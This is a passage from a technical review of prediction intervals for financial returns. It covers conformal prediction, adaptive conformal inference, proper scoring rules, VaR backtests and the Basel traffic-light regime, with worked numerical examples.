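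All of these results are for point forecasts, so they don't show whether the models' intervals are reliable in markets. Evidence from other fields suggests that the intervals are reasonable on average but unreliable in particular periods. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five pretrained models and found them better calibrated than two baselines and not generally overconfident. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* argues that pooling forecasts for all horizons, as that test did, can hide errors that cancel out. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations, 80% intervals from TimesFM-3 contained 81% of outcomes overall, but the share ranged from 58% to 92% depending on the type and length of the series. Cho and Matteson found that three models' 80% intervals for daily bike rentals contained close to 80% of outcomes overall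 but less than 60% in some periods.

### Split conformal prediction

Because conformal prediction relies on past errors, it works with any model, including one that produces only point forecasts. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Use it to forecast a separate set of n outcomes, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
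3. Sort the errors and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add that error to the new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

Suppose the errors in nine calibration months were 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11 and 16 percentage points. An 80% interval uses the error at position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8 in this list, which is 11. If the new forecast is 1%, the interval runs from −10% to 12%.

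The rule works because, if next month is no different in kind from the nine calibration months, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a probability of 8/10 of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 11. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, although a poor model will have large errors and therefore wide intervals. Higher coverage requires a larger calibration set. Nine errors can support a 90% interval, which uses the largest of them, but a 95% interval requires at least 19 errors and a 99% interval at least 99.

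Past errors contain both outcome noise and the model's own mistakes, so the interval allows for both without separating them. The basic interval has the same width every month, whether the market is calm or turbulent. To make the width vary with market conditions, a forecaster can divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation before sorting, then multiply the chosen value by the standard deviation predicted for the new month.

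Another remedy, conformalized quantile regression, starts from the model's own quantile forecasts. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives its score as the distance by which an outcome falls outside the forecast interval, or a negative number if the outcome falls inside. If the model's interval is −12% to 14% and the score at the required rank is 1.5 percentage points, the corrected interval is −13.5% to 15.5%. A negative score at that rank would narrow the interval.

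### Why market data break the guarantee

The ranking argument requires exchangeable data, and returns are not exchangeable because volatile days cluster. When a volatile period begins, the next error is more likely to be among the largest than among the smallest.

Intervals can cover far fewer outcomes than intended if volatility rises after calibration. Suppose daily forecast errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1% throughout the calibration period, so the 90% interval is about ±1.6%. If a crisis then doubles the standard deviation to 2%, the same interval contains only 59% of outcomes.

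One response is to keep only the most recent errors, as the market-forecasting system in *ARTEMIS* (2026) does with a rolling window. But ten days into a crisis, a 250-day window still includes 240 days from before it. A shorter window reacts faster but has too few errors to estimate a tail quantile reliably, and neither window keeps the original guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) groups the main alternatives into four families, which weight past errors unequally, work with blocks of consecutive observations, update the errors of an ensemble, or adjust the error level itself.

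### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès took the last of these routes in 2021. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps the target miss rate α fixed, at 10% for example, but builds each day's interval with a working error level αₜ that changes after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. With a 10% target miss rate, a miss lowers the working level by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows it, so nine hits cancel one miss. After ten misses in a row, a working level that began at 10% would be 5.5%, and the method would build the next interval as if the target coverage were 94.5% instead of 90%.

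The guarantee follows from the fact that the working level cannot wander far. If it falls below zero, the method makes the interval infinitely wide, so the next outcome is certain to be a hit and the level rises. If it goes above one, the interval is empty and the next outcome is a miss. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Because every miss and hit moves it by a known amount, the number of misses is limited too. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T days

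|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting level. The bound holds for any data whatever, even a series chosen by an opponent, and it shrinks to zero as T grows.

The bound shrinks slowly, however. With a starting level of 10%, a step size of 0.005 and 1,000 trading days (about four years), it is 0.905/5 = 0.181, so the formula guarantees only that the miss rate is no higher than 28.1%. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take 18,100 trading days, or about 72 years.

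The same proof gives a tighter limit on excess misses, the error that matters most to an investor. Misses in excess of the target lower the working level, which can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005. The excess is therefore at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, so there can be at most 121 misses in 1,000 days, a rate of 12.1%. The weaker limit of 18.1 points comes from the opposite error, in which the intervals are too wide and there are too few misses.

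Even 12.1% is a four-year average and does not protect an investor on any particular day. Starting from a level of 10%, the method could miss on 23 days in a row at the start of a crash before the interval became infinite. With a larger step size, the method reacts faster and the bound is tighter, but the intervals become erratic. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row would make the interval infinite.

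### The stock-volatility experiment

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily squared returns of individual stocks, a rough measure of volatility. Each day they fitted a GARCH model to the last 1,250 trading days and forecast the next squared return. They divided past errors by the forecast variance and built a 90% interval from the last 1,250 of these ratios. They compared the adaptive method with a version that kept the error level at 10%, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days.

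The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected by chance if each day had an independent 10% probability of a miss. The fixed version's coverage moved far from 90% for long periods. For example, it failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and put four in the main comparison because the fixed version clearly failed on them. That choice exaggerates how much the adaptive method would improve coverage for a typical stock, although they report that it performed well on all 12.

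The result also depended on dividing the errors by the forecast variance. When Gibbs and Candès used the raw errors, the adaptive method's coverage swung much more widely around 90%, because the size of a typical raw error changes with the market. GARCH evidently captured much of the change in volatility, and the adaptive update corrected for the rest.

The best step size depends on how fast the market changes, which nobody knows in advance. In an extension first released in 2022, Gibbs and Candès run eight copies of the method side by side, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. They average the eight working levels, giving more weight to copies with a low recent pinball loss. In a new test on Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae, local coverage stayed near 90% with both scaled and raw errors.

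The extension also addresses a criticism by Bastani and colleagues, who argued that the original method might get average coverage right only by overcorrecting, making intervals too narrow one week and too wide the next. If so, coverage should be too high on days with a low working level and too low on days with a high one. Gibbs and Candès grouped the days by working level and found coverage close to 90% in most groups.

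Many later studies build on this update. *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes versions that forecast the coming errors or reduce the step size over time, and other researchers have applied the idea to Value-at-Risk. Cho and Matteson point out that updates based only on hits and misses make the same adjustment for a return just outside the interval as for a crash far outside it, whereas GARCH responds to the size of the shock. They prove that after a sufficiently large jump in volatility, a GARCH correction comes closer to the right width at the next step than quantile tracking, a related method that adjusts the width directly.

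The tests measured how far coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts typically strayed from 80%. For electricity demand one to four steps ahead, the figure was 8.0 percentage points for Chronos's own intervals, 15.4 after adaptive conformal inference and 5.7 after the GARCH correction. Perfect intervals with independent misses would stray by about 4 points. The adaptive method can evidently make local coverage worse, though none of the four datasets was financial and the GARCH correction's advantage faded at longer horizons.

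### How the methods compare

No method in the table below guarantees 90% coverage on turbulent days unless its model of turbulence is right. Combining methods helps, as in the stock-volatility experiment, where GARCH varied the interval width from day to day and the conformal step corrected the average coverage. Adaptive conformal inference also needs prompt feedback, and with monthly returns, 1,000 updates would take 83 years.

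| Method | What it needs | Uncertainty it captures | What it guarantees | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | Past returns and an assumed distribution | Outcome noise | Correct coverage if the formula, parameters and distribution are right | Tails too thin; no warning of scheduled news |
| Quantile regression | Many outcomes, especially in the tails | Outcome noise | Correct quantiles only with ample data and a stable market | Crossing quantiles; poor extreme quantiles |
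| Distribution network | A family of distributions and much data | Outcome noise | The same, if the family is also right | Overfitting makes the spread too small |
| Ensemble or Bayesian approximation | Several trained models, or a prior | Model uncertainty, plus outcome noise if each model predicts a spread | None for practical approximations | Models share the same mistake |
| Pretrained model | The recent history of the series | Mainly outcome noise | None for a new series | Good average coverage hides bad periods |
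| Split conformal prediction | Any model and a separate calibration set | Both, without separating them | At least the stated coverage on average, if data are exchangeable | Too narrow when volatility jumps |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Any model and an outcome after each forecast | Both, without separating them | The target miss rate in the long run, for any data | Slow to react, or erratic if the step size is large |

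## How are calibration and sharpness judged, and must one be given up for the other?

A forecaster can reach 90% coverage with useless intervals, for example by giving a range from −100% to 1,000% on nine days in ten and an impossible value on the tenth. Narrow intervals are also easy to produce if coverage is ignored. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore proposed that forecasters make their predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before the outcomes arrive, whereas calibration depends on the outcomes as well.

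### When narrower intervals cost coverage

A forecaster with no new information faces a trade-off between calibration and sharpness. If returns are normal, cutting the width of a 90% interval by a tenth lowers its coverage to 86%, and cutting the width by half lowers it to 59%.

Better information can narrow the intervals at the same coverage. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. Each round's mean was drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome varied around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. The "ideal" forecaster knew each round's mean, while the "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The "unfocused" forecaster knew the mean but blended the right distribution with one shifted up or down by 1. The fourth, named after Hamill, assigned each forecast at random to one of three students, one of whom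 forecast too high, one too low and one too wide.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

The usual check of a whole predictive distribution does not distinguish these forecasters either. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are right, all PIT values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their histogram is flat. A U shape suggests that the distributions are too narrow, a hump that they are too wide, and a slope that they are biased. All four forecasters had nearly flat histograms, although only one was using the information properly.

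The same paper reports a test on real data, 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a site on the border of Oregon and Washington. A standard time-series model produced 90% intervals that covered 90.4% of outcomes and averaged 6.55 metres per second wide. A model that also used readings from two nearby weather towers produced intervals 19% narrower, with 88.4% coverage. If the errors were normally distributed, narrowing the first model's intervals by 19% without new information would have reduced their coverage to about 82%, so most of the gain in sharpness came from a better model with better data.

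Intervals for stock returns are harder to narrow without losing coverage. If a model explains a share R² of the variance of returns, the interval's width is multiplied by √(1 − R²). Narrowing it by a tenth would take an R² of 19%, and Barendse and Cheng's best model had an R² of 0.33%. A volatility forecast can help more, but it affects which days have wide intervals more than it affects the average width.

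### Right on average, wrong when it matters

Suppose each day's return in a market is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1% on calm days, which make up 80% of the total, and 3% on turbulent days, which make up the other 20%. A forecaster who ignores the difference can reach 90% coverage with a constant interval of about ±2.37%. That interval contains 98% of returns on calm days but only 57% on turbulent ones. In a year of 250 trading days, about 21 of the 25 misses would fall on the 50 turbulent days.

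A forecaster who can tell calm days from turbulent ones would use an interval of ±1.645% on calm days and ±4.93% on turbulent days. Each covers 90% of returns on its kind of day. Their average width is 4.61 points, against 4.74 for the constant interval, so average coverage and average width barely reflect the improvement.

Average coverage and width can favour intervals that are too narrow on turbulent days. Suppose a contest rewards the narrowest intervals that have 90% coverage overall. The winning intervals in this market are about ±1.87% on calm days and ±3.42% on turbulent ones, with an average width of 4.36 points. The contestant gives up width on turbulent days, when the danger is greatest, because a point of width adds less coverage then than on calm days.

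| Intervals | Calm-day coverage | Turbulent-day coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 98% | 57% | 4.74 |
| Narrowest with 90% overall | 94% | 75% | 4.36 |
| 90% on each kind of day | 90% | 90% | 4.61 |

The sharpness principle needs a stricter form of calibration than a flat PIT histogram. Gneiting and colleagues give examples in which forecasts with a flat histogram have a smaller average variance than the true distributions. They conjecture that the ideal forecast is the sharpest one under a sufficiently strict definition of calibration, but they deliberately do not state the conjecture precisely. They prove only a limited version, in which the forecaster issues the same distribution every time. If that forecaster's PIT histogram is flat, the variance of the forecast is at least as large as the average of the true variances.

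Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, note that the strictest form of calibration, exact coverage for every possible set of inputs, is impossible to guarantee without further assumptions about the data. A forecaster may have seen no earlier day like today, and so have no past errors from which to learn the right width. In practice, researchers check coverage within a few broad groups, such as high- and low-volatility days. Each group is smaller than the whole sample, so its coverage is harder to measure.

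Average coverage also doesn't show whether outcomes miss the interval on the high or low side. In one of Cuonzo and Deliu's simulations, where the data had a long lower tail, standard conformal intervals covered 90.5% of outcomes. Almost all of the other 9.5% fell below the lower end, compared with an intended 5%. Calibrating the two ends separately reduced the lower misses to 4.8% but made the intervals 15% wider. For an investor who owns the asset, the standard intervals would have understated the risk of a loss beyond the lower end by almost half.

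### The interval score

A scoring rule combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u with a stated coverage of 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

Lower scores are better. At the 90% level, α is 0.1, so each percentage point by which the return falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 points of width. If a stock returns −15%, an interval from −12% to 14% misses by 3 points and scores 26 + 20 × 3 = 86. An interval from −20% to 22% contains the return, so its score is just its width, 42. If the return had been 3%, both intervals would have contained it, and the narrower one would have scored better, with 26 against 42.

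Over many months, the interval that fits the true distribution scores best. If returns are normal with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 8%, the narrower interval scores an average of 33.0 and the wider one 42.4. An overconfident interval from −6% to 8%, which would cover only 62% of outcomes, averages 47.6.

With a multiplier of 20, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the 90% interval they actually believe. As in the baker's problem, raising the upper end improves the expected score until the added width equals the expected reduction in penalties, which happens when the outcome has a 1/20 chance of lying above the interval. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best ends are the 5% and 95% quantiles. If the multiplier were 10, a forecaster who knew the true distribution would do best to submit the 80% interval and label it 90%.

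In the market with calm and turbulent days, the average interval score is 7.77 for the constant intervals, 6.26 for the narrowest set, and 5.78 for the intervals with 90% coverage on both kinds of day. The score ranks the three sets correctly without information about which days are turbulent, because large misses on those days add large penalties.

Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, split the average score into the average width plus a penalty, which is a multiplier times the miss rate times the average size of a miss. They simulated forecasts of economic growth and built 80% intervals, for which the multiplier is 10. With 500 past errors from 30 years, their most flexible method had the narrowest intervals, at 3.94 points, against 4.07 for intervals from the true distribution. Its intervals covered 76.1% of outcomes, while the true intervals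 covered 80.0%. Its penalty was 0.56 higher, which outweighed the 0.13-point reduction in width and gave it a worse score, 6.01 against 5.58.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The interval score uses only two quantiles. To judge a whole predictive distribution, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. Let F(x) be the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than x, and let y be the actual outcome. The score is

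CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 for values at or above the outcome and 0 for values below it. A perfect forecast would jump from 0 to 1 exactly at the outcome, and the score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and that jump.

An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the outcome. The second is a credit for spread, without which a forecaster would do best to put all the probability on the median.

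For a point forecast, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error, so the CRPS can compare points with distributions in the same units. Suppose again that the stock's return is normal with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 8%. If the return is −15%, a point forecast of 1% scores 16 and the full distribution scores 11.6. If the return is exactly 1%, the point forecast does better, scoring 0 against the distribution's 1.9. On average, the distribution scores 4.51 and the point forecast 6.38.

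In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, all four forecasters had about 90% coverage, but their CRPS (lower is better) was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused one and 0.78 for the climatological one. For wind speed, the model with the extra weather data had a CRPS of 0.97, against 1.12 for the standard time-series model, and its score was lower in all seven months. If the two models had been equally good, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128.

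The M6 investment-forecasting competition used the ranked probability score, which evaluates probability forecasts for ordered categories. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast and observed cumulative probabilities, so a forecast that favours a category next to the correct one is penalised less than one that favours a distant category.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. The interval score, the CRPS and the logarithmic loss used to train distribution networks are all proper. According to *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, this property encourages honest forecasts and discourages hedging. A forecaster who widens an interval for safety, or narrows it to look confident, should expect a worse score given their own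 beliefs. This argument applies to the expected score, so a forecaster may still gain by submitting a bold forecast in a contest where only first place earns a prize.

Proper scores all rank the same forecast best on average, but they can rank the others differently. If the true standard deviation is 8%, the average CRPS, where lower is better, is 4.88 for a forecaster who reports 4% and 5.25 for one who reports 16%. The logarithmic loss favors the forecaster who reports 16%, because it penalizes halving the spread more than doubling it. Someone worried about overconfidence may therefore prefer the logarithmic loss, though a single outcome that was given almost no probability can dominate its average.

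### Testing the number of misses

A score ranks competing forecasts, but it doesn't show whether a model's stated probability is believable. For that, a tester can compare the number of misses with the number expected. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, developed the standard test for Value-at-Risk, and it works for any interval. Let p be the stated miss rate, T the number of days, x the number of misses and q = x/T the observed miss rate. The test statistic is

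LR = 2[x ln(q/p) + (T − x) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better the observed rate explains the data than the stated rate does. The tester rejects a model when the statistic exceeds 3.84, because a correct model should produce a value that high only about 5% of the time in a long sample.

Suppose that a bank's 1% VaR has six misses in 250 days, when the expected number is 2.5. The observed rate is 2.4%, and

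LR = 2[6 ln(2.4) + 244 ln(0.976/0.99)] = 3.56,

so the model passes. Seven misses would give 5.50 and a rejection. Zero misses give 5.03, which also leads to rejection, this time for being too cautious. But a correct model has an 8% chance of no misses in 250 days, so the real rate of false alarms is about 9.5% instead of 5%.

The test also often fails to detect bad models. If losses exceed a model's limit on 2% of days, twice the stated rate, the number of misses still falls between one and six in about 76% of years, and the model passes. With 1,000 days of data, or four years, its chance of passing falls to about 22%, but the market and the model may both have changed by then.

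Calibration is hard to test in the tail because misses there are rare. A 90% interval that covers only 80% would have about 50 misses in 250 days instead of 25, and Kupiec's test would detect that more than 99% of the time. But a good result at the 90% level is weak evidence about the 1% quantile, because the shape of the tail may be wrong. *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* warns that the low power of such tests can let inaccurate models pass. The Basle Committee, which sets international standards for banks, also acknowledges that test results alone are sometimes inconclusive.

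### Testing whether misses cluster

Kupiec's test ignores the order of the misses. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, distinguishes having the right number of misses from having independent misses, where a miss today does not make one tomorrow more likely. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, observed that most researchers checked only the overall number, even when volatility clearly changed over time. His independence test compares the miss rate on days after a miss with the rate on days after a hit.

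Suppose that each turbulent day has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The constant interval of ±2.37% then has about a 34% chance of missing on the day after a miss and a 7% chance on the day after a hit. A typical year of 250 days might have 25 misses, eight of them on the day after another miss. Kupiec's statistic is still zero, because the observed miss rate is exactly 10%.

For Christoffersen's test, the tester sorts the 249 pairs of consecutive days:

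| | Miss today | Hit today |
|---|---|---|
| Miss yesterday | 8 | 17 |
| Hit yesterday | 17 | 207 |

The miss rate is 32% (8/25) after a miss and 7.6% (17/224) after a hit. The test compares the likelihood of the data under these two rates with that under a single rate of 25/249. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 10.6, far above the threshold of 3.84, so the tester rejects independence. Testers can also add this statistic to Kupiec's and compare the sum with 5.99 to test coverage and independence together.

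At the 1% level, there are again too few misses for the test to be reliable. Suppose a VaR model has three misses in 250 days. If no two are consecutive, the independence statistic is 0.07 and the model passes easily. If two are consecutive, the statistic is 5.4 and the model fails.

The test also overlooks clusters in which misses do not fall on consecutive observations. Daily misses on Monday, Wednesday and Friday of the same week, for example, count as isolated. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found Christoffersen's test unsuitable for intraday returns on futures on the FTSE 100 index of large UK shares when volatility followed a regular cycle. If every morning is turbulent, misses can recur a day apart with many hits in between. They studied a modified version of the test and a separate test based on regression, which can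 check whether other information, such as the time of day, predicts misses.

### Does a better score mean a better decision?

Gneiting and colleagues cite a result by Diebold and others that all users prefer the ideal forecaster, whatever their loss function. Real forecasts are imperfect, and two investors can reasonably rank them differently.

A proper score averages over many decisions. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1, as if the user were equally likely to face the baker's problem at every ratio of costs. An investor's one decision may depend mainly on the mean, and a risk manager may need only the 1% quantile, so neither would choose the equal weights that the CRPS uses.

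Suppose a stock's monthly excess return is normal with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 8%. Forecaster A has the right mean but gives a standard deviation of 6%. Forecaster B has the right standard deviation but gives a mean of −0.2%. B has the better average CRPS, at 4.56 against 4.59.

A risk manager who needs the 5% VaR should also prefer B, the forecast with the better score. The stock would lose more than B's limit of 13.4% in 3.6% of months, but it would lose more than A's limit of 8.9% in 10.9% of months, which is more than twice the stated rate.

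A mean-variance investor with a risk aversion of 5 should prefer A. With A's forecast, the investor would put 56% of their wealth in the stock, which is too much but still gives a utility of about +0.06% a month. With B's forecast, they would short the stock with 6% of their wealth, for a utility of about −0.07%. B's 1.2-point error in the mean hardly affects its CRPS because it is small next to the noise in the outcome, but it changes the direction of the trade.

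Someone using the forecasts for a particular decision can instead score them by how well they serve that decision. For a VaR limit, the natural score is the pinball loss at the required quantile, and for a portfolio it is the utility of the resulting positions. Both are noisier than the CRPS in a small sample, since the first depends heavily on a few extreme days and the second on a mean return that takes decades of data to estimate.

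## Do calibrated intervals make better risk limits?

Limiting trading losses is the clearest case of a decision that needs an interval. A bank with $100 million in shares wants to know how much it could lose by tomorrow evening. The forecast mean return doesn't help, because it is close to zero for a single day. The 99% VaR is the loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days, which makes it the lower end of a one-sided 99% prediction interval for the return. In the GARCH example, a 5% fall in price raised the standard deviation from 1.41% to 2.07%. Under a normal distribution, the 99% VaR for each $100 million in shares would rise overnight from $3.3 million to $4.8 million, while the mean forecast would stay near zero.

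Banks use VaR to cap the risk that each trading desk, or group of traders, can take. A desk with a cap of $4 million could hold about $122 million in shares on the first day and $83 million on the second. The desk takes more risk than the bank intended if the VaR forecast is too low, and gives up positions that the bank would have allowed if it is too high. Regulators also use VaR to test the models that banks use to calculate their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

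### The Basel traffic-light test

The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the international standard, and the version in force in August 2026 dates from January 2023. It requires a bank to compare its one-day 99% VaR with its trading results on each of the past 250 trading days. A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds the VaR or if either figure is missing. The bank counts exceptions separately for its actual results and for the results it would have had with the previous evening's positions unchanged. The larger count determines its zone and the multiplier on its capital requirement.

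| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A perfect model has 2.5 exceptions a year on average, so luck strongly affects the yearly count. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a perfect model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions, while a model whose limits fail on 2% of days has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. The committee found that no single threshold makes it rare both to reject an accurate model and to accept an inaccurate one, so it uses three zones.

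The guidance also explains the multipliers. Five exceptions in 250 days imply coverage of 98%. If trading results are normal, the 99% quantile is about 1.13 times as far from the mean as the 98% quantile, and multiplying 1.50 by 1.13 gives the multiplier of 1.70. The other multipliers follow nearly the same rule. For example, ten exceptions imply coverage of 96%, so the ratio is 1.33 and the multiplier is 2.00. The guidance warns that heavy-tailed results may need larger increases.

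The multiplier in the table can offset an understatement of risk but not an overstatement. If results are normal and capital is proportional to the model's standard deviation times the multiplier, a model that understates the standard deviation by a quarter has about ten exceptions a year. The bank then holds 0.75 × 2.00 = 1.50 times the true standard deviation, the same as with a perfect model. A model that overstates it by a quarter has about one exception every two years, and the bank holds 1.25 × 1.50 = 1.875 times the true standard deviation, which is 25% too much. Understating risk is still the worse problem, because the bank's desks can take a third more risk than their caps were meant to allow, and in the red zone its supervisor may forbid the model.

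Each trading desk must also pass its own test. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must switch to the standardised approach, in which regulators' formulas determine the capital. These thresholds are lenient, since a perfect model would average 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions. But good coverage alone isn't enough, because the desk must also show that the daily profits and losses in its risk model match those from the bank's own pricing systems.

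A better VaR forecast can reduce a bank's required capital only if the bank uses an internal model, and many choose not to. The rules come from the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), a Basel reform that national authorities are still adopting and revising. As of May, the US proposal had no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). In Europe, temporary relief granted in June did little to encourage banks to use internal models (Bautzer 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). BMO and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, chose the standardised approach (Wood 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers interviewed by Wilkes expected further reform to increase the use of internal models only slightly (Wilkes 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk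 managers say*).

### Adding a safety margin

Recent studies of conformal VaR correct an existing VaR forecast much as conformalized quantile regression corrects an interval, but only on the loss side. For a 99% VaR, they add the 99% quantile of past errors, where each error is a day's loss minus that day's VaR forecast. This correction is negative if the past forecasts were too cautious.

*Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) compares several ways of calculating the margin. The simplest gives equal weight to every error in a moving window. Time-weighting gives a k-day-old error a weight of e^(−λk), so with λ = 0.005 an error counts half as much after 139 days. Regime-weighting also gives more weight to errors from days when recent volatility was similar to today's, so in a crisis it can draw on errors from an earlier crisis instead of those from a calm previous month.

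Schmitt tested the methods on a broad index of US shares over 1,751 trading days, from January 2018 to the end of 2024. The three starting models were historical simulation (the relevant quantile of the last 500 daily returns), GARCH with a Student's t distribution, and a machine-learning model using decision trees for quantile regression. Each cell below gives the share of days on which the loss exceeded the 99% VaR, followed by the average VaR as a percentage of the portfolio.

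| Margin | Historical simulation | GARCH | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83%; 3.41 | 1.94%; 2.60 | 4.05%; 1.98 |
| Equal weights | 1.71%; 4.30 | 0.97%; 3.29 | 0.91%; 3.72 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1.48%; 4.57 | 1.14%; 3.30 | 1.14%; 3.79 |
| Time-weighted | 0.86%; 4.93 | 0.86%; 3.25 | 0.91%; 3.75 |
| Time- and regime-weighted | 0.63%; 5.21 | 0.63%; 3.81 | 0.80%; 3.13 |

Without a margin, all three models set their limits too low. The machine-learning model, which uses decision trees, was the worst. Losses exceeded its limits about ten times a year, enough to put it in the red zone. Time-weighting brought the rate of exceedances close to the 1% target for all three models, but it made the average GARCH limit 25% larger and nearly doubled the average decision-tree limit.

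Schmitt reasonably calls time-weighting a strong default, but its advantage over the alternatives is small. On GARCH forecasts, time-weighting had 15 exceptions in seven years and adaptive conformal inference had 20. Schmitt repeated the test on 16 portfolios of US shares, grouped by industry or by company size and valuation, using the settings chosen for the index. With GARCH, the average distance from the 1% target was 0.11 percentage points for adaptive conformal inference, 0.16 for time-weighting and 0.21 for equal weights. Time-weighting had the lowest average limit, at 3.88% against 3.99% and 4.03% for the other two. It was the most accurate method for historical simulation and close to the best for decision trees.

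Gibbs and Candès's more elaborate extension of adaptive conformal inference, which runs eight copies of the method side by side, did worse. Its limits failed on 1.5% to 1.9% of days, and Kupiec's test rejected it for all three models. Schmitt's explanation is that a window of 252 days contains too few errors to estimate a 1% quantile. Time-weighting has the same problem if old errors lose their weight too quickly. With λ = 0.01, the weights add up to the equivalent of only about 100 days, and the method's correction for small samples then raises the limit to almost the largest recent error. In Schmitt's test with historical simulation, this raised the average limit to 7.44% and reduced exceptions to 0.29% of days.

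Schmitt also proves a lower bound on the coverage of weighted margins, but it is weak. The bound is 99% minus twice the average distance between the past error distributions and today's, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the average distance is 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is only 89%. The proof also assumes that errors are independent given the market's volatility. The case for time-weighting therefore depends on the test results.

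The tests don't show a clear advantage for machine learning over GARCH. With time-weighting, the decision trees needed a higher average limit than GARCH for about the same coverage. With regime-weighting, their average limit was lower than that of time-weighted GARCH on the index (3.13% against 3.25%) and almost equal to it across the 16 portfolios (3.92% against 3.88%). Schmitt did not test pretrained time-series models. Brini's mixed results for volatility are only indirect evidence about these models, but give little reason to expect a large gain from them.

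### Coverage in crises

Schmitt sorted the test days into five equal groups by recent volatility. In the most turbulent group, historical simulation with adaptive conformal inference had exceptions on 2.29% of days, compared with 1.14% for time-weighting and 0.86% for regime-weighting. The adaptive method widens the limit only after an exception, so it reacts late. Each group has only about 350 days, so these percentages correspond to eight, four and three exceptions.

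The 16 portfolios show the same order. In the most turbulent group, the limits from historical simulation failed on 3.55% of days with no margin, 1.64% with adaptive conformal inference, 1.21% with time-weighting and 0.82% with regime-weighting. The portfolios went through the same crises on the same dates, so they provide weaker support than 16 separate tests would. The added protection also required much larger limits, which averaged 5.54% with time-weighting and 6.27% with regime-weighting, compared with 3.89% with no margin.

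With GARCH, the time-weighted limits failed too often in calm markets, on 2.28% of days in the calmest group compared with 0.57% in the most turbulent. This is probably because GARCH sets its lowest limits after a quiet spell, so the first shock can easily exceed them. Adaptive conformal inference had the same weakness, failing on 2.85% of the calmest days.

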